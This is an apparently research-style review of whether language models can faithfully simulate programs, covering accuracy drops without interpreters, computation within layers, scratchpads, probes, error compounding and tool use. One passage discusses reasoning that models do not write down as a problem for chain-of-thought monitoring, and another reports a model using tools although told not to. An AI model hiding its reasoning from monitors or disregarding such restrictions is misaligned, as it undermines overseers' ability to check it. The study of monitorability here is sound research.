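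In one example, the task is to rearrange a list so that smaller numbers come as early as possible, when only numbers close in value may be swapped. The generated program correctly found the groups of positions that could be swapped and sorted the numbers in each group. But it filled the positions in the order it had found them instead of from left to right. The pseudocode did not mention the order of the positions. The model simulating it filled them from left to right, as the task requires, and got the right answer.

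Han and colleagues say pseudocode has the advantage because it leaves out the details where programs go wrong. The model could also have been answering from the problem statement instead of following the pseudocode. The simulation prompt includes the full problem and an instruction to give the result of running the test input "on the provided problem". When repeated simulations of the pseudocode disagreed, the system used a prediction made without pseudocode.

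The scores on the full set of 442 problems are consistent with this. GPT-4 Turbo scored 74.1 percent when it simulated pseudocode and 74.2 percent when it reasoned from the problem without a program. Simulating Python code gave 72.2 percent, and running it gave 75.5 percent. On average, writing and simulating a program did no better than reasoning from the problem alone. Combining executed code with simulated pseudocode raised accuracy to 81.1 percent because the two methods tend to fail on different problems, so unfaithful simulation can help someone who only needs the correct output.

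### The effect on the accuracy drop

In Han and colleagues' data, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was only 3.3 points lower when it simulated Python code than when an interpreter ran the code. But the model could have reached this accuracy without executing the code, since it scored slightly higher with no program than it did in simulation.

The same could happen on GSM8K. If Codex had written each program, ignored it, and solved the question in prose, its accuracy would have dropped by about 6.4 points instead of 48.8. A model that wrote equally good programs and simulated them faithfully, but mispredicted the outputs of 9 percent of the correct ones, would also show a drop close to 6.4 points.

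Wrong programs skew the comparison further, because a model that simulates a wrong program faithfully gets the same wrong answer as the interpreter, while a model that ignores the program may still answer the question correctly. If two models write the same programs, the less faithful one can therefore look like the better simulator.

In Tong and colleagues' experiment, the models wrote a wrong program but still gave the right answer in only 1.61 percent of attempts. But they solved just 17 percent of those problems in prose, so they could seldom have done this even if they had ignored every program they wrote.

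Unfaithful simulation can also make the drop larger. Suppose a question adds a twist to a familiar problem, and the model's program handles it correctly. If the model then gives the answer to the familiar version, the result counts as mis-simulation, even though no calculation went wrong.

Final-answer simulation on GSM8K may be an extreme case, in which Codex made little use of its programs, since it did little better there than when it answered directly. If so, the 48.8-point drop mostly reflects how rarely Codex could solve a word problem without written steps, and is weak evidence about its ability to execute code. The plus-sign test could settle whether current models follow their own programs. Researchers would give a model the question and an altered version of its own program, ask for the program's output, and count how often the model answers the question instead of giving the altered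 program's output.

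## Computing within the layers and computing by writing steps

A model that follows its program faithfully can do the calculation in two ways, neither of which uses an outside tool. It can compute within the layers, meaning inside its forward passes, without writing down any intermediate result. Or it can compute by writing steps, putting each result into the text and reading it back. Final-answer simulation allows only the first, while prose and state traces allow both.

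### The path of a value through the network

The models discussed here are transformers, as are nearly all current language models. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, from the previous layer's hidden states for that token and all earlier tokens. Information can therefore move forward through the text and up through the layers, but a result that first appears in layer 40 cannot reach layer 10, even at a later token.

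Suppose a model has written the three-line program for the pen problem and must now give the output at once. The calculation could go like this, with invented layer numbers:

1. At `36`, the end of the first line, the network has seen both factors. It has 30,492 ready by layer 20.
2. At `5219`, on the second line, it needs the value of `pens`. It can read that value only from layer 21 upward, and it has 25,273 ready by layer 40.
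3. At `7`, on the third line, it reads the new value from layer 41 upward and reaches 3,610 by layer 60.
4. At the point where the output begins, it reads 3,610 in a higher layer still and produces the first digits.

The network can thus start calculating while it is still writing the program, even though it doesn't need the product to predict the line break after `36`. But each operation has to start above the layer where the previous one finished. A network with 70 layers would have room for these three operations but not for a fourth that took another 20 layers. Adding comments or blank lines to the program would give the network more tokens to work at, but no more layers.

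Writing each value down removes this restriction. If the model writes 30492 after the first line, those digits enter the next forward pass at the first layer, so the model can use all its layers for the subtraction. Once it has written 25273, it can use all of them again for the division. The model never has to fit more than one line's work into its layers, however many lines the program has.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) introduced opaque serial depth as a measure of computation within the layers. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes it as the longest path through a computation that doesn't pass through something people can interpret, such as a written token. In final-answer simulation, the whole path from 847 to 3,610 is opaque in this sense. The program is readable, but it contains none of the values.

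This may be why having a program raised Codex's score only 3.5 points above direct answering. The program's tokens return to the first layer, so the network no longer needs its layers to work out the plan. But it still has to do all the calculation within them, and calculation was the harder part for the models that Cheng and colleagues tested without written steps.

### What fixed depth rules out

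Merrill and Sabharwal proved this restriction formally in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) by comparing transformers with threshold circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each check whether enough of their inputs are on. They showed that a family of constant-depth threshold circuits can do the same job as any transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps. Constant depth means that the longest chain of gates stays the same length however long the input is, although the total number of gates can grow.

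The proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that the numbers inside the network become only slightly more precise as the input gets longer. Deriving an actual limit from it also requires assuming that circuits of this kind cannot solve certain problems whose steps seem to need doing in order, such as following a long series of swaps among five objects or evaluating a true-or-false expression of any size. Most complexity theorists believe this second assumption, but nobody has proved it.

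Both problems have counterparts in BIG-Bench Hard's tasks on shuffled objects and Boolean expressions. In final-answer simulation, text-davinci-003 scored 24 percent on shuffled objects and 90 percent on Boolean expressions. The theorem cannot explain either score, because it concerns what happens as the number of swaps or brackets grows without limit, and the test questions are short.

It doesn't explain the results on GSM8K either. Constant-depth threshold circuits can add, multiply and divide whole numbers of any length, so they can also do three such operations in a row. So a fixed number of layers doesn't rule out running a program like the one for the pen problem. Nye and colleagues give another reason for caution in a footnote about a related bound on the total computation in one pass. They note that a large transformer might in effect memorize the right answers for all the inputs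 that matter in practice, such as all those up to a certain size.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal asked how much written steps add. A number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little. If the number grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can follow any process with a fixed, finite set of states, such as the arrangements of five objects, however many swaps there are. If it can grow as any polynomial in the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. (The last two results assume a slight generalization of the standard architecture.)

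The theory supports a limit on long computations within the layers, but not on ordinary programs when the model can write enough steps. These results concern what a network could do with some setting of its weights. Training may not find that setting, so a trained model may still fail at a problem the network could solve in principle.

### Predicting outputs before and after scratchpads

The idea of having models write out program states came from an earlier failure to predict what programs would output. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) tested Google models with up to 137 billion parameters on MBPP, their collection of about a thousand basic programming problems. The largest model solved 59.6 percent of the test problems, where a problem counted as solved if any of 80 attempts passed the tests. They then gave the same model correct programs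 for these problems and asked it what each would output for a given input.

They varied whether the prompt included the program's code, an English description of the problem, or example inputs with their outputs. In the first column of results, the model had to predict one output, with two examples if the prompt had any. In the second, it had to get two outputs right, with one example.

| Percent correct | One output | Two outputs |
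|---|---|---|
| Code | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| Description | 17.6 | 8.4 |
| Code and description | 15.6 | 9.0 |
| Examples | 27.2 | 10.2 |
| Code and examples | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| Description and examples | 28.6 | 12.8 |
| All three | 24.6 | 9.8 |

The model did about as well with only the description as with only the code, although the code determines the output exactly and the description often leaves details open. Adding the code to the description made no clear difference. Austin and colleagues suggest that models are in some sense not really "reading" the source code. Training the model on 5,236 examples of the task raised its score with code alone only slightly, from 16.4 to 20.8 percent.

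But a model might also read the code correctly, be unable to finish the calculation within its layers, and have to guess the output from what the program seemed to be for. The scores would look much the same. Nye and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, proposed this kind of explanation. They argued that asking for the output directly makes the model do everything in one forward pass, so it cannot spend more computation on harder problems.

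Their remedy was a scratchpad, a stretch of text where the model writes intermediate results before its answer. They expected it to help in three ways. The model can take as many steps as the problem needs. It can look back at earlier results in the text instead of keeping them all in its hidden states. Writing a result also forces the model to choose definite digits, which should stop small inaccuracies from building up.

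They compared direct answers with scratchpads on polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, and on short generated Python programs with loops and small numbers:

| Percent correct | Direct | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, examples in the prompt | 8.8 | 20.1 |
| Polynomials, after training | 31.8 | 50.7 |
| Python, examples in the prompt | 11 | 26.5 |
| Python, after training | 20 | 41.5 |

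Scratchpads roughly doubled accuracy in most of these comparisons. The 26.5 percent figure, however, depends on a change to the scoring. The last line of a trace was supposed to give the result under the name `output`, but the model kept using the program's name for it, `v0`. Under the original rule, the model would have scored close to zero, because correct results under the wrong name would have counted as errors.

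On the human-written MBPP programs, scratchpads didn't help at first. After training on 374 problems, the model got every test right on 5.1 percent of the programs with a scratchpad and 10.3 percent without one. Traces are long and unfamiliar text, and the model had seen few of them. With much more training data, the scratchpad score rose to 26.6 percent. Both comparisons leave out more than half of the 500 test problems, because their traces didn't fit into the 512 tokens the model could write.

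Training with scratchpads gives models intermediate results to learn from, which could by itself explain why they do better than models trained without scratchpads. To test this, Nye and colleagues took models that had learned to add with a scratchpad and trained them further to give the sum directly. These models did no better than ones that had never used a scratchpad, so the benefit came mainly from writing the steps while answering.

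The addition experiment also illustrates the difference between what an architecture allows and what a model learns. The researchers trained models with up to a billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits. The larger models learned the task with a scratchpad, but even the largest failed without one. Constant-depth circuits can add numbers of any length, so the theorem on fixed depth doesn't explain this failure. The networks may have had too few layers, or training may not have found a method that fit within the layers they had.

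Written traces can also show mistakes when the final output is correct. After the first round of training on MBPP, the model predicted 24.6 percent of individual outputs correctly but wrote a fully correct trace only 6.7 percent of the time, so at least about 73 percent of its correct outputs followed a trace with a mistake. For the best-trained version, the figures were 46.0 and 41.9 percent, which puts that share at about 9 percent or more.

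### The case against reading 23.2 percent as a ceiling

Codex scored 65.6 percent when it reasoned in prose, so the network could do better than 23.2 percent without a tool. This undermines Gao and colleagues' conclusion that models cannot execute their own plans.

A defender of their conclusion could reply that working in prose is a different procedure. In final-answer simulation, the model commits to a complete plan and must then carry it out. In prose it works out one quantity at a time and chooses each step based on the previous result, without ever having a complete plan. On this view, the prose score measures how well Codex can improvise a solution and leaves open whether it can execute a program it has already written.

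A model executing a program has to keep track of which value belongs to which name, which it can avoid in prose by repeating the number it needs. Li and colleagues tested a model that did worse on GSM8K when it wrote the program's states than when it used prose, perhaps partly because it had to follow a fixed program.

The results of Ye and colleagues count against the reply, though. Their model did about as well when it wrote all its equations first and then solved them in sentences as it did in ordinary prose, so fixing the plan in advance didn't hurt its performance. This isn't conclusive, because the question was still in the prompt and the model could have ignored its equations. But it fits the simpler explanation that performance depended on whether the model could write down its results.

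Making this reply also means giving up the stronger claim. If the same network's score nearly triples when it follows a different procedure, the low score depends on the first procedure as well as the network. "Incapable of executing" would then mean incapable of executing without writing anything down. That restriction matters to anyone who needs an immediate answer, but few people would say that someone who needs paper to do long division can't do it.

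The 23.2 percent score comes from one prompt. Codex might have scored higher with another prompt, even one that also required an immediate answer and so kept the computation within the layers. Nobody can now check this on Codex, but researchers have tested this on other models.

### What models can answer without writing

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested 17 models on arithmetic written in Python, requiring them to answer immediately. Every problem has five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. A typical problem is `(77 - -56) - (-65 - (((-35 * 23) // 30) * -68))`, which equals 2,034. Five of its six operations form a chain, each needing the result of the one before.

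This is nearly the same task as final-answer simulation of a one-line program, except that the model didn't write the line itself. Greenblatt gave the problem once, gave it ten times in a row, or followed it with filler, which was simply the numbers from 1 to 100. The table shows seven of the models:

| Percent correct | Problem once | Ten times | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 68.3 | 31.8 |
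| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 60.3 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 6.7 |

The best models of late 2025 could thus do about half of these calculations within their layers. Without written steps, text-davinci-003 got almost none of the similar expressions in BIG-Bench Hard right, even though their numbers are smaller. The amount a model can compute without written steps evidently changes a great deal between generations.

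Repeating the problem raised Opus 4.5's score by 13 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 15, although neither model wrote any intermediate results. Their scores with the problem given once therefore also understated what they could compute within the layers. The older models gained nothing. They included GPT-3.5, the model in the table most closely related to Codex, so this kind of prompt change may not have helped Codex much either.

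The extra text cannot add layers, but it adds tokens at which the network can compute. A comment on Redwood Research's blog describes how this could help. Because the filler tokens come after the problem, the network can use the problem to compute something at those tokens, and the passes that produce the answer can read the results. Filler placed before the problem would be useless for this purpose, because the computation at a token cannot use later tokens. Repeating the problem may help further, because the network processes the first `77` without access to what is subtracted from it, but can use the whole expression when it processes the second copy.

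The type of filler seems to matter little. On a second test of fairly easy competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 45 percent without filler, 51 percent after numbers or meaningless Latin text, and 50 percent after rows of dots. Extra text can also disrupt a model, as the table shows for Gemini 3 Pro.

Earlier work found no benefit from filler in commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. *Let's Think Dot by Dot (2024)* reviews those results but shows that filler can match a chain of thought on certain tasks. It also warns against drawing conclusions about larger models from the failures of the models of the time, and the results for Opus 4.5 and Gemini suggest the warning was justified.

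Written steps still help far more. On the same competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 90.6 percent when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, about twice its score without written reasoning.

A model can also answer correctly without written steps by recalling the answer from training. On several well-known collections of competition problems, Opus 4.5 answered 80 to 90 percent correctly without written steps, and it did as well on hard problems as on easy ones. Greenblatt took this as a strong sign that the model had seen the answers in training, and put together a less familiar set of problems. The arithmetic problems are less likely to have been memorized, since a computer generated them at random.

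Models have improved further since then. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2026, treats reasoning that models don't write down as a problem for oversight. The institute measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without written steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models tested before it solved problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes.

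These times estimate how difficult a problem is, which can differ from how long its calculation is. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes looking for an approach that the model finds immediately, and the calculation that follows may be short. A program with hundreds of dependent steps could be much harder to run within the layers, even though a student would find every step trivial.

Part of the progress seems to come from better general training. In a study at OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their perplexity before any further training is lower. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Some changes to the architecture also helped.

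One such change, running the layers more than once for each token, would directly affect the argument about depth. In a network that does this, called a looped transformer, a value that appears in the last layer can go back to the first without being written down. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. If the number of loops is fixed, the depth is larger but still fixed, and Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem still applies. If the network can run more loops on longer problems, one of the theorem's assumptions no longer holds.

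Better computation within the layers would reduce the accuracy drop in final-answer simulation, even if the model became no better at writing traces of a program's execution. A model could also become very good at writing traces and still show a large drop when it has to answer immediately.

### Finding program states inside the network

So far the evidence about computation within the layers has come from the models' answers. Researchers can also look for intermediate values in the hidden states, usually with a probe. A probe is a small, separate model trained to predict some fact, such as the value of a variable, from the hidden states alone. If it succeeds on new cases, the hidden states contain information about that fact.

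Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used probes to test whether a model tracks a program's state while writing it. The programs steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid, with commands to move, turn, and put down or pick up markers. Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 random programs. Each program came after five examples of the grid before and after the program ran, but the training text never showed the states in between.

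By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4 percent of new sets of examples. As it wrote, Jin and Rinard used probes to predict where the robot would be at that point in the program, which way it would face, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The combined accuracy was 63.2 percent with the simplest kind of probe and 82.3 percent with the most powerful. In the second half of training, this accuracy rose closely in step with the model's ability to write correct programs.

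But a probe with enough capacity might itself compute the robot's position from a record of the commands. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the commands new meanings and trained new probes on the same hidden states. One version only swapped left and right turns, and the other changed every command. If the hidden states held just a list of commands, the probes should have recovered the new meanings as easily as the real ones.

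| Accuracy of the probe, in percent | Real meanings | Turns exchanged | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The real meanings were easier to recover every time, which suggests that the model had computed something about the robot's actual state. But the differences were small for the two-layer probe, so that probe could evidently do much of the interpreting itself.

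Jin and Rinard also probed for states the program had not reached yet. For two commands ahead, the best probe scored 77.3 percent, compared with 75.6 percent for assuming that the state would not change. For one command ahead, it scored 79.2 percent, below the 83.9 percent for the same assumption. This is weak evidence that the model plans ahead.

The experiment does support the first steps of the calculation described for the pen problem, in which a network computes values at a program's tokens while still writing the program. However, the setting was very simple, since the programs had no loops, conditions or arithmetic on large numbers, and the model had learned nothing else.

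### Decoded values and used values

A probe can show that a value is present in the hidden states, but the model may never use it. The robot's position might be a by-product of some other calculation and not affect which command the model writes next. The close match between the probes' accuracy and the model's success doesn't show that the model uses the position, since both could improve with training for separate reasons.

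To show that a model uses a value, researchers have to change that value inside the network and see whether the output changes accordingly. Jin and Rinard changed only the meanings that their probes had to learn, not the model, so their experiment does not test this. They describe an earlier experiment that does, using a transformer trained on records of Othello games. When researchers edited the board position in its hidden states, the transformer produced moves consistent with the edited board.

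In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a transformer to find the value of a variable that a program sets equal to another variable, which may in turn be set equal to a third. The chains had up to four links, and the programs also contained irrelevant chains. By changing the model's hidden states, they found that it used those states as memory and that particular parts of the network carried values from one token to another. A transformer can therefore learn to look up variables within its layers, at least over short chains.

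A model doesn't always need one stage of computation per step. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Li, Guo and Andreas trained models to follow a series of swaps and examined the methods they learned. The models combined neighboring swaps into pairs, then combined the pairs, and so on, so 16 swaps take four rounds instead of 16. The number of stages needed depends on the longest chain of steps left after any such regrouping, and the number of lines in a program can be a poor guide to that length.

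Accuracy does not show any of this. Suppose a model in final-answer simulation gives 3,580 for the pen problem when the right answer is 3,610. It may never have computed the product, or it may have computed 30,492 in a layer too high for the subtraction to use. The subtraction may have used a different number, or the division may have gone wrong. The network might also have reached 3,610 and then written something else, as the models in Abdollahi and colleagues' study sometimes did at the end of a correct written trace.

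These failures have different remedies. More layers would help if the model computed the product in too late a layer, and practice in arithmetic would help if it got the division wrong. Writing out the values would help with most of the failures, so even a large improvement from state traces doesn't show which failure was responsible.

An experiment on the hidden states could narrow it down. Researchers would run the model on the program with 848 boxes instead of 847, which changes the product from 30,492 to 30,528 and the output from 3,610 to 3,615. They would then run it on the original program and, at the token `36`, replace one layer's hidden state with the one from the altered run. If the answer changed to 3,615, the model must have used something stored in that hidden state. If the answer stayed at 3,610 even though a probe could read 30,492 in the original hidden state, the model was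 probably getting the product from somewhere else or not using it.

Such tests require access to the network's internals. OpenAI offered code-davinci-002 only as a service that returned text, so nobody outside the company could have used these tests to find out why it scored 23.2 percent.

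## How the drop grows with the length of the computation

A model that writes down its intermediate results no longer has to fit the whole calculation into its layers, but each step it writes is another chance to make a mistake. The last premise of the argument that the accuracy drop shows a limit is that the remaining errors come from the network, not from its training or from how much it could write. Testing this premise requires finding out whether accuracy still drops when the model can write at length, and if so, why.

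### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before, and a single wrong step spoils the answer. It then gets through *n* steps with probability *p* to the power *n*. In percent:

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 90 | 37 | 0.004 |
| 99.9 | 99 | 90 | 37 |
| 99.99 | 99.9 | 99 | 90 |

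An interpreter running a correct program would score 100 percent at any program length. So for a model that is 99 percent accurate at every step, the drop grows from 10 points on ten-step programs to 63 points on hundred-step programs. The same model can therefore show very different drops in two experiments just because one used longer programs.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to get the number of steps a model can complete with a given chance of success *s*:

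```
steps = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance of completing 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point in single-step accuracy can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long.

The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that errors are independent, that the model never corrects itself, and that it carries out every step. Sinha and colleagues use it only as an illustration, because these assumptions don't hold for real models. Accuracy falls faster than the formula predicts if one mistake makes the next more likely, and more slowly if the model notices and repairs its mistakes. If the model finds a shortcut, the number of steps in the program is a poor measure of how hard the problem was.

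### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning by giving models both the plan and the facts needed to carry it out. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn was like one pass through a one-line loop, in which the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total.

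Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn when giving only the running total. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline was not just due to earlier errors carrying forward.

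Sinha and colleagues then rewrote each model's earlier answers. When all of these were correct, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so the length of the text itself reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. But all the models, including the largest, did worse at turn 100 as the researchers put more wrong answers into the record. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

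Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer kept about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. So the assumption of independent errors fails badly for some models and only a little for others, depending on their training and whether they write out their reasoning.

In another test, the model received all the words at once and had to give their sum. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list that each model could add with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six words, not even DeepSeek-V3 with 670 billion parameters. With written reasoning, the limit was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. If the simple formula held, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,800 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro one in 540.

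These error rates are rough, since a model can add numbers in groups. Sinha and colleagues also note that a network could in theory add a whole list in parallel within its layers, so they repeated the test with products of two-by-two matrices, which most likely cannot be computed in parallel this way when the list is long. The models could not multiply even two matrices without written steps, but written reasoning again helped a great deal.

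### Unable or unreliable

*L0-Reasoning Bench* (Sun, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) tested state traces on a wider range of programs than simple list sums, including programs with loops, conditions and lists. A computer generated the programs at random, and their only arithmetic and comparisons were addition, subtraction and equality checks. The prompt showed four traces of the same program on other inputs, and the model had to write the trace for a new input. A single wrong line made the whole trace wrong.

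The programs came in four groups, with average traces of 13, 80, 164 and 246 steps. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, got over 95 percent of the shortest traces right and 82 percent of the longest. The formula predicts a much larger decline, from 95 or 96 percent at 13 steps to between 38 and 46 percent at 246. Some of the errors on short programs probably had nothing to do with length, such as a misread instruction or a formatting error.

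GPT-4o wrote an average of 112.5 correct steps before its first error, out of a possible 125.8, but completed only 76.4 percent of the traces. Sun and colleagues found that it often skipped steps toward the end, so its chance of error wasn't constant either.

They also let the open models try each problem 31 times:

| Percent of traces correct | One attempt | Most common of 31 | At least one of 31 |
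|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.5 | 97.4 | 97.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 86.6 | 96.1 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.0 | 73.1 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 11.5 | 33.9 |

QwQ-32B failed in 13 percent of single attempts but almost never failed all 31 attempts on a program, so it could execute nearly every program in the set, but not reliably. The smallest Llama model never produced a correct trace for about two thirds of the programs. That is closer to inability, though a model with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt would also fail all 31 attempts about 73 percent of the time.

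Most of the experiments on the accuracy drop used one answer per question. A score of 87 percent in such an experiment could come from a model that always solves the same 87 percent of the problems and never solves the rest, or from one that solves every problem 87 percent of the time.

### Short to write, long to trace

Even a model that never made a mistake could fail on a long program by running out of room. This program takes a few dozen tokens to write:

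```
total = 0
for i in range(1, 1000001):
    total = total + i * i % 7
```

One example program squares each whole number up to a million, divides each square by 7 and adds up the remainders. At 20 tokens per pass through the loop, a state trace would take 20 million tokens.

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, build a formal argument on this difference. They call a strategy feasible under a budget of *B* tokens if the model can carry it out with the prompt, its own text and any exchange with a tool totaling at most *B* tokens. Tracing a loop in words takes a number of tokens that grows at least in proportion to the number of passes, while writing the loop as code takes a nearly constant number. So for any budget, once a loop has enough passes, a model can use the strategy only with an interpreter.

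Better accuracy per step doesn't remove this limit, but the limit applies to carrying out a particular algorithm, and the model may not need that algorithm to find the output. In the program above, the remainders repeat every seven passes as 1, 4, 2, 2, 4, 1, 0, which add up to 14. A million passes contain 142,857 full cycles and one extra pass, so the output is 142,857 × 14 + 1, or 1,999,999. A model that uses this cycle can work out the output in a few lines, and it is still simulating the program faithfully. Other programs, such as cryptographic hash functions, scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody knows how to get the result without doing the steps.

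Lin and Xu also tested Qwen3-8B on 512 hard competition problems, with answers of up to 16,384 tokens and 256 attempts at each problem. The model solved 15.4 percent of the problems only with a Python interpreter and 1.8 percent only in text. However, they had trained the version with the interpreter by reinforcement learning and apparently compared it with the original model, so some of the gain may come from the training. The interpreter also helped by about nine points on problems that depend mostly on mathematical insight, where tracing long loops is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

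### The Boolean-circuit task

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) reports the largest recent gap between models with and without code execution. The task is to work out a hidden rule one term at a time. Each row of data contains twelve bits and a series of on-off switches, one for each term in the rule. A term consists of three of the twelve positions, and it fires if its switch is on and the bits in all three positions are 1. The row's label is 1 if an odd number of terms fire and 0 otherwise.

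The model receives the terms found so far and 32 labeled rows. In all of these rows the switch for the next term is on and the switches for later terms are off. The model has to name the three positions that make up the next term. It can do so in three stages:

1. For each row, count how many of the known terms fire.
2. Compare the count with the label. If 14 known terms fire, for instance, the label would be 0 without the new term, so a label of 1 means that the new term fired too.
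3. Find the three positions that contain a 1 in every row where the new term fired.

There are 220 possible sets of three positions, so a guess is right less than half a percent of the time. Koplow and colleagues call the number of known terms the depth of the problem. They generate the rules at random, so a model is very unlikely to have seen one in training. They also build the rows so that the labels are almost useless to a model that ignores the known terms.

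Koplow and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 at depths of 15, 127 and 255. At depth 127, each model solved 3 of 100 problems without tools, only slightly better than guessing. When the models could write and run code, one solved all 50 problems and the other solved 49. The researchers conclude that accuracy without tools collapses as depth grows, and that writing and running programs prevents this.

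The gap of more than 90 points differs slightly from the accuracy drop as defined for programs that a model simulates. Without tools, the models could reason in any way they liked and didn't have to write a program first. With tools, they could use the interpreter for feedback as well as calculation, by running several programs and correcting their code after seeing the results. This feedback seems to matter, because a small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, did better the more rounds of execution and revision it was allowed, and a single program was often not enough at large depths.

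"Depth" is also a slightly misleading word for what the task varies, because the known terms in a row can be checked in any order. A problem of depth 127 therefore doesn't require 127 steps that each depend on the one before. About half the switches for known terms are on, which leaves around 64 terms to check in each of 32 rows, or about 2,000 checks. If any error made the answer wrong, one error in about 580 checks would be enough to lower accuracy to 3 percent. The true error rate could be somewhat higher, since overlooking one row in which the new term fired usually wouldn't change the answer.

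That error rate is low, but it is far higher than the one in 9,800 implied by GPT-5's score on lists of words. At one error in 9,800 checks, a model would solve about 81 percent of the circuit problems at depth 127. Checking three bits against a list may be more error-prone than adding small numbers, or the models may not have done all 2,000 checks. At 20 tokens each, the checks would take about 40,000 tokens, so a model might run out of room or stop early and guess.

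Which of these happened depends on how much the models were allowed to write and how much they wrote. Koplow and colleagues refer to an appendix for the two leading models' token budget, but it isn't there. The score of 3 percent is therefore good evidence that these models needed a tool in this setting, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't have done the calculation with a larger token budget.

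Making sure that a model works without tools can also be difficult. In an earlier version of the study, which used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, Opus often used tools even though the prompt told it not to. This inflated its score without tools, and the researchers had trouble telling which answers were affected.

### A working program and no interpreter

Koplow and colleagues also ran a test closer to the original experiments on simulation. Qwen3 models still had in context a program they had written that had already worked, but they could no longer run code. Their accuracy fell to between 0 and 0.4 percent, no better than guessing.

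This result resembles Gao and colleagues', with newer models and a more extreme outcome, but it doesn't show whether simulating a program is harder for these models than solving the problem in their own way. They had already scored near chance at depth 31 without tools or a program, so their scores had almost no room to fall. The test shows only that having a correct program didn't help them without the interpreter.

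Accuracy alone also doesn't show whether the models simulated the program step by step. A model that worked through the rows but made a mistake in the twentieth would get the same score as one that guessed the wrong output.

The models may have had enough room for a compact simulation. At depth 31 there are about 500 checks, or some 10,000 tokens at 20 tokens per check. Koplow and colleagues gave the 4-billion-parameter models a context of 32,768 tokens and the 30-billion-parameter models 81,920, though the prompt and the earlier exchange take up part of that. But a simple program would loop over all 31 terms in all 32 rows, for a total of 992 passes. At 50 tokens per pass, a complete state trace would need about 50,000 tokens, more than the smaller models' whole context.

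A better test would use problems that the models can sometimes solve without tools. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking did fairly well at small depths, and its accuracy dropped sharply only around depth 15. Testing it at depth 7, for example, could show whether having a working program raises or lowers its accuracy when the program can't be run. Giving the model several token budgets would help distinguish running out of tokens from making mistakes in the calculation.

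### Longer runs of real programs

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* varies the length of a run by changing the program's input. It uses 371 Python and C++ programs, most from programming contests, and gives each one a shorter and a longer run. For the longer run, the model must also predict the values of certain variables at a point inside a loop and again just after the loop ends. In one program, the loop runs 5 times on the shorter input and 1,002 times on the longer one.

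With reasoning set high and no tools, the models scored as follows:

| Percent correct | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
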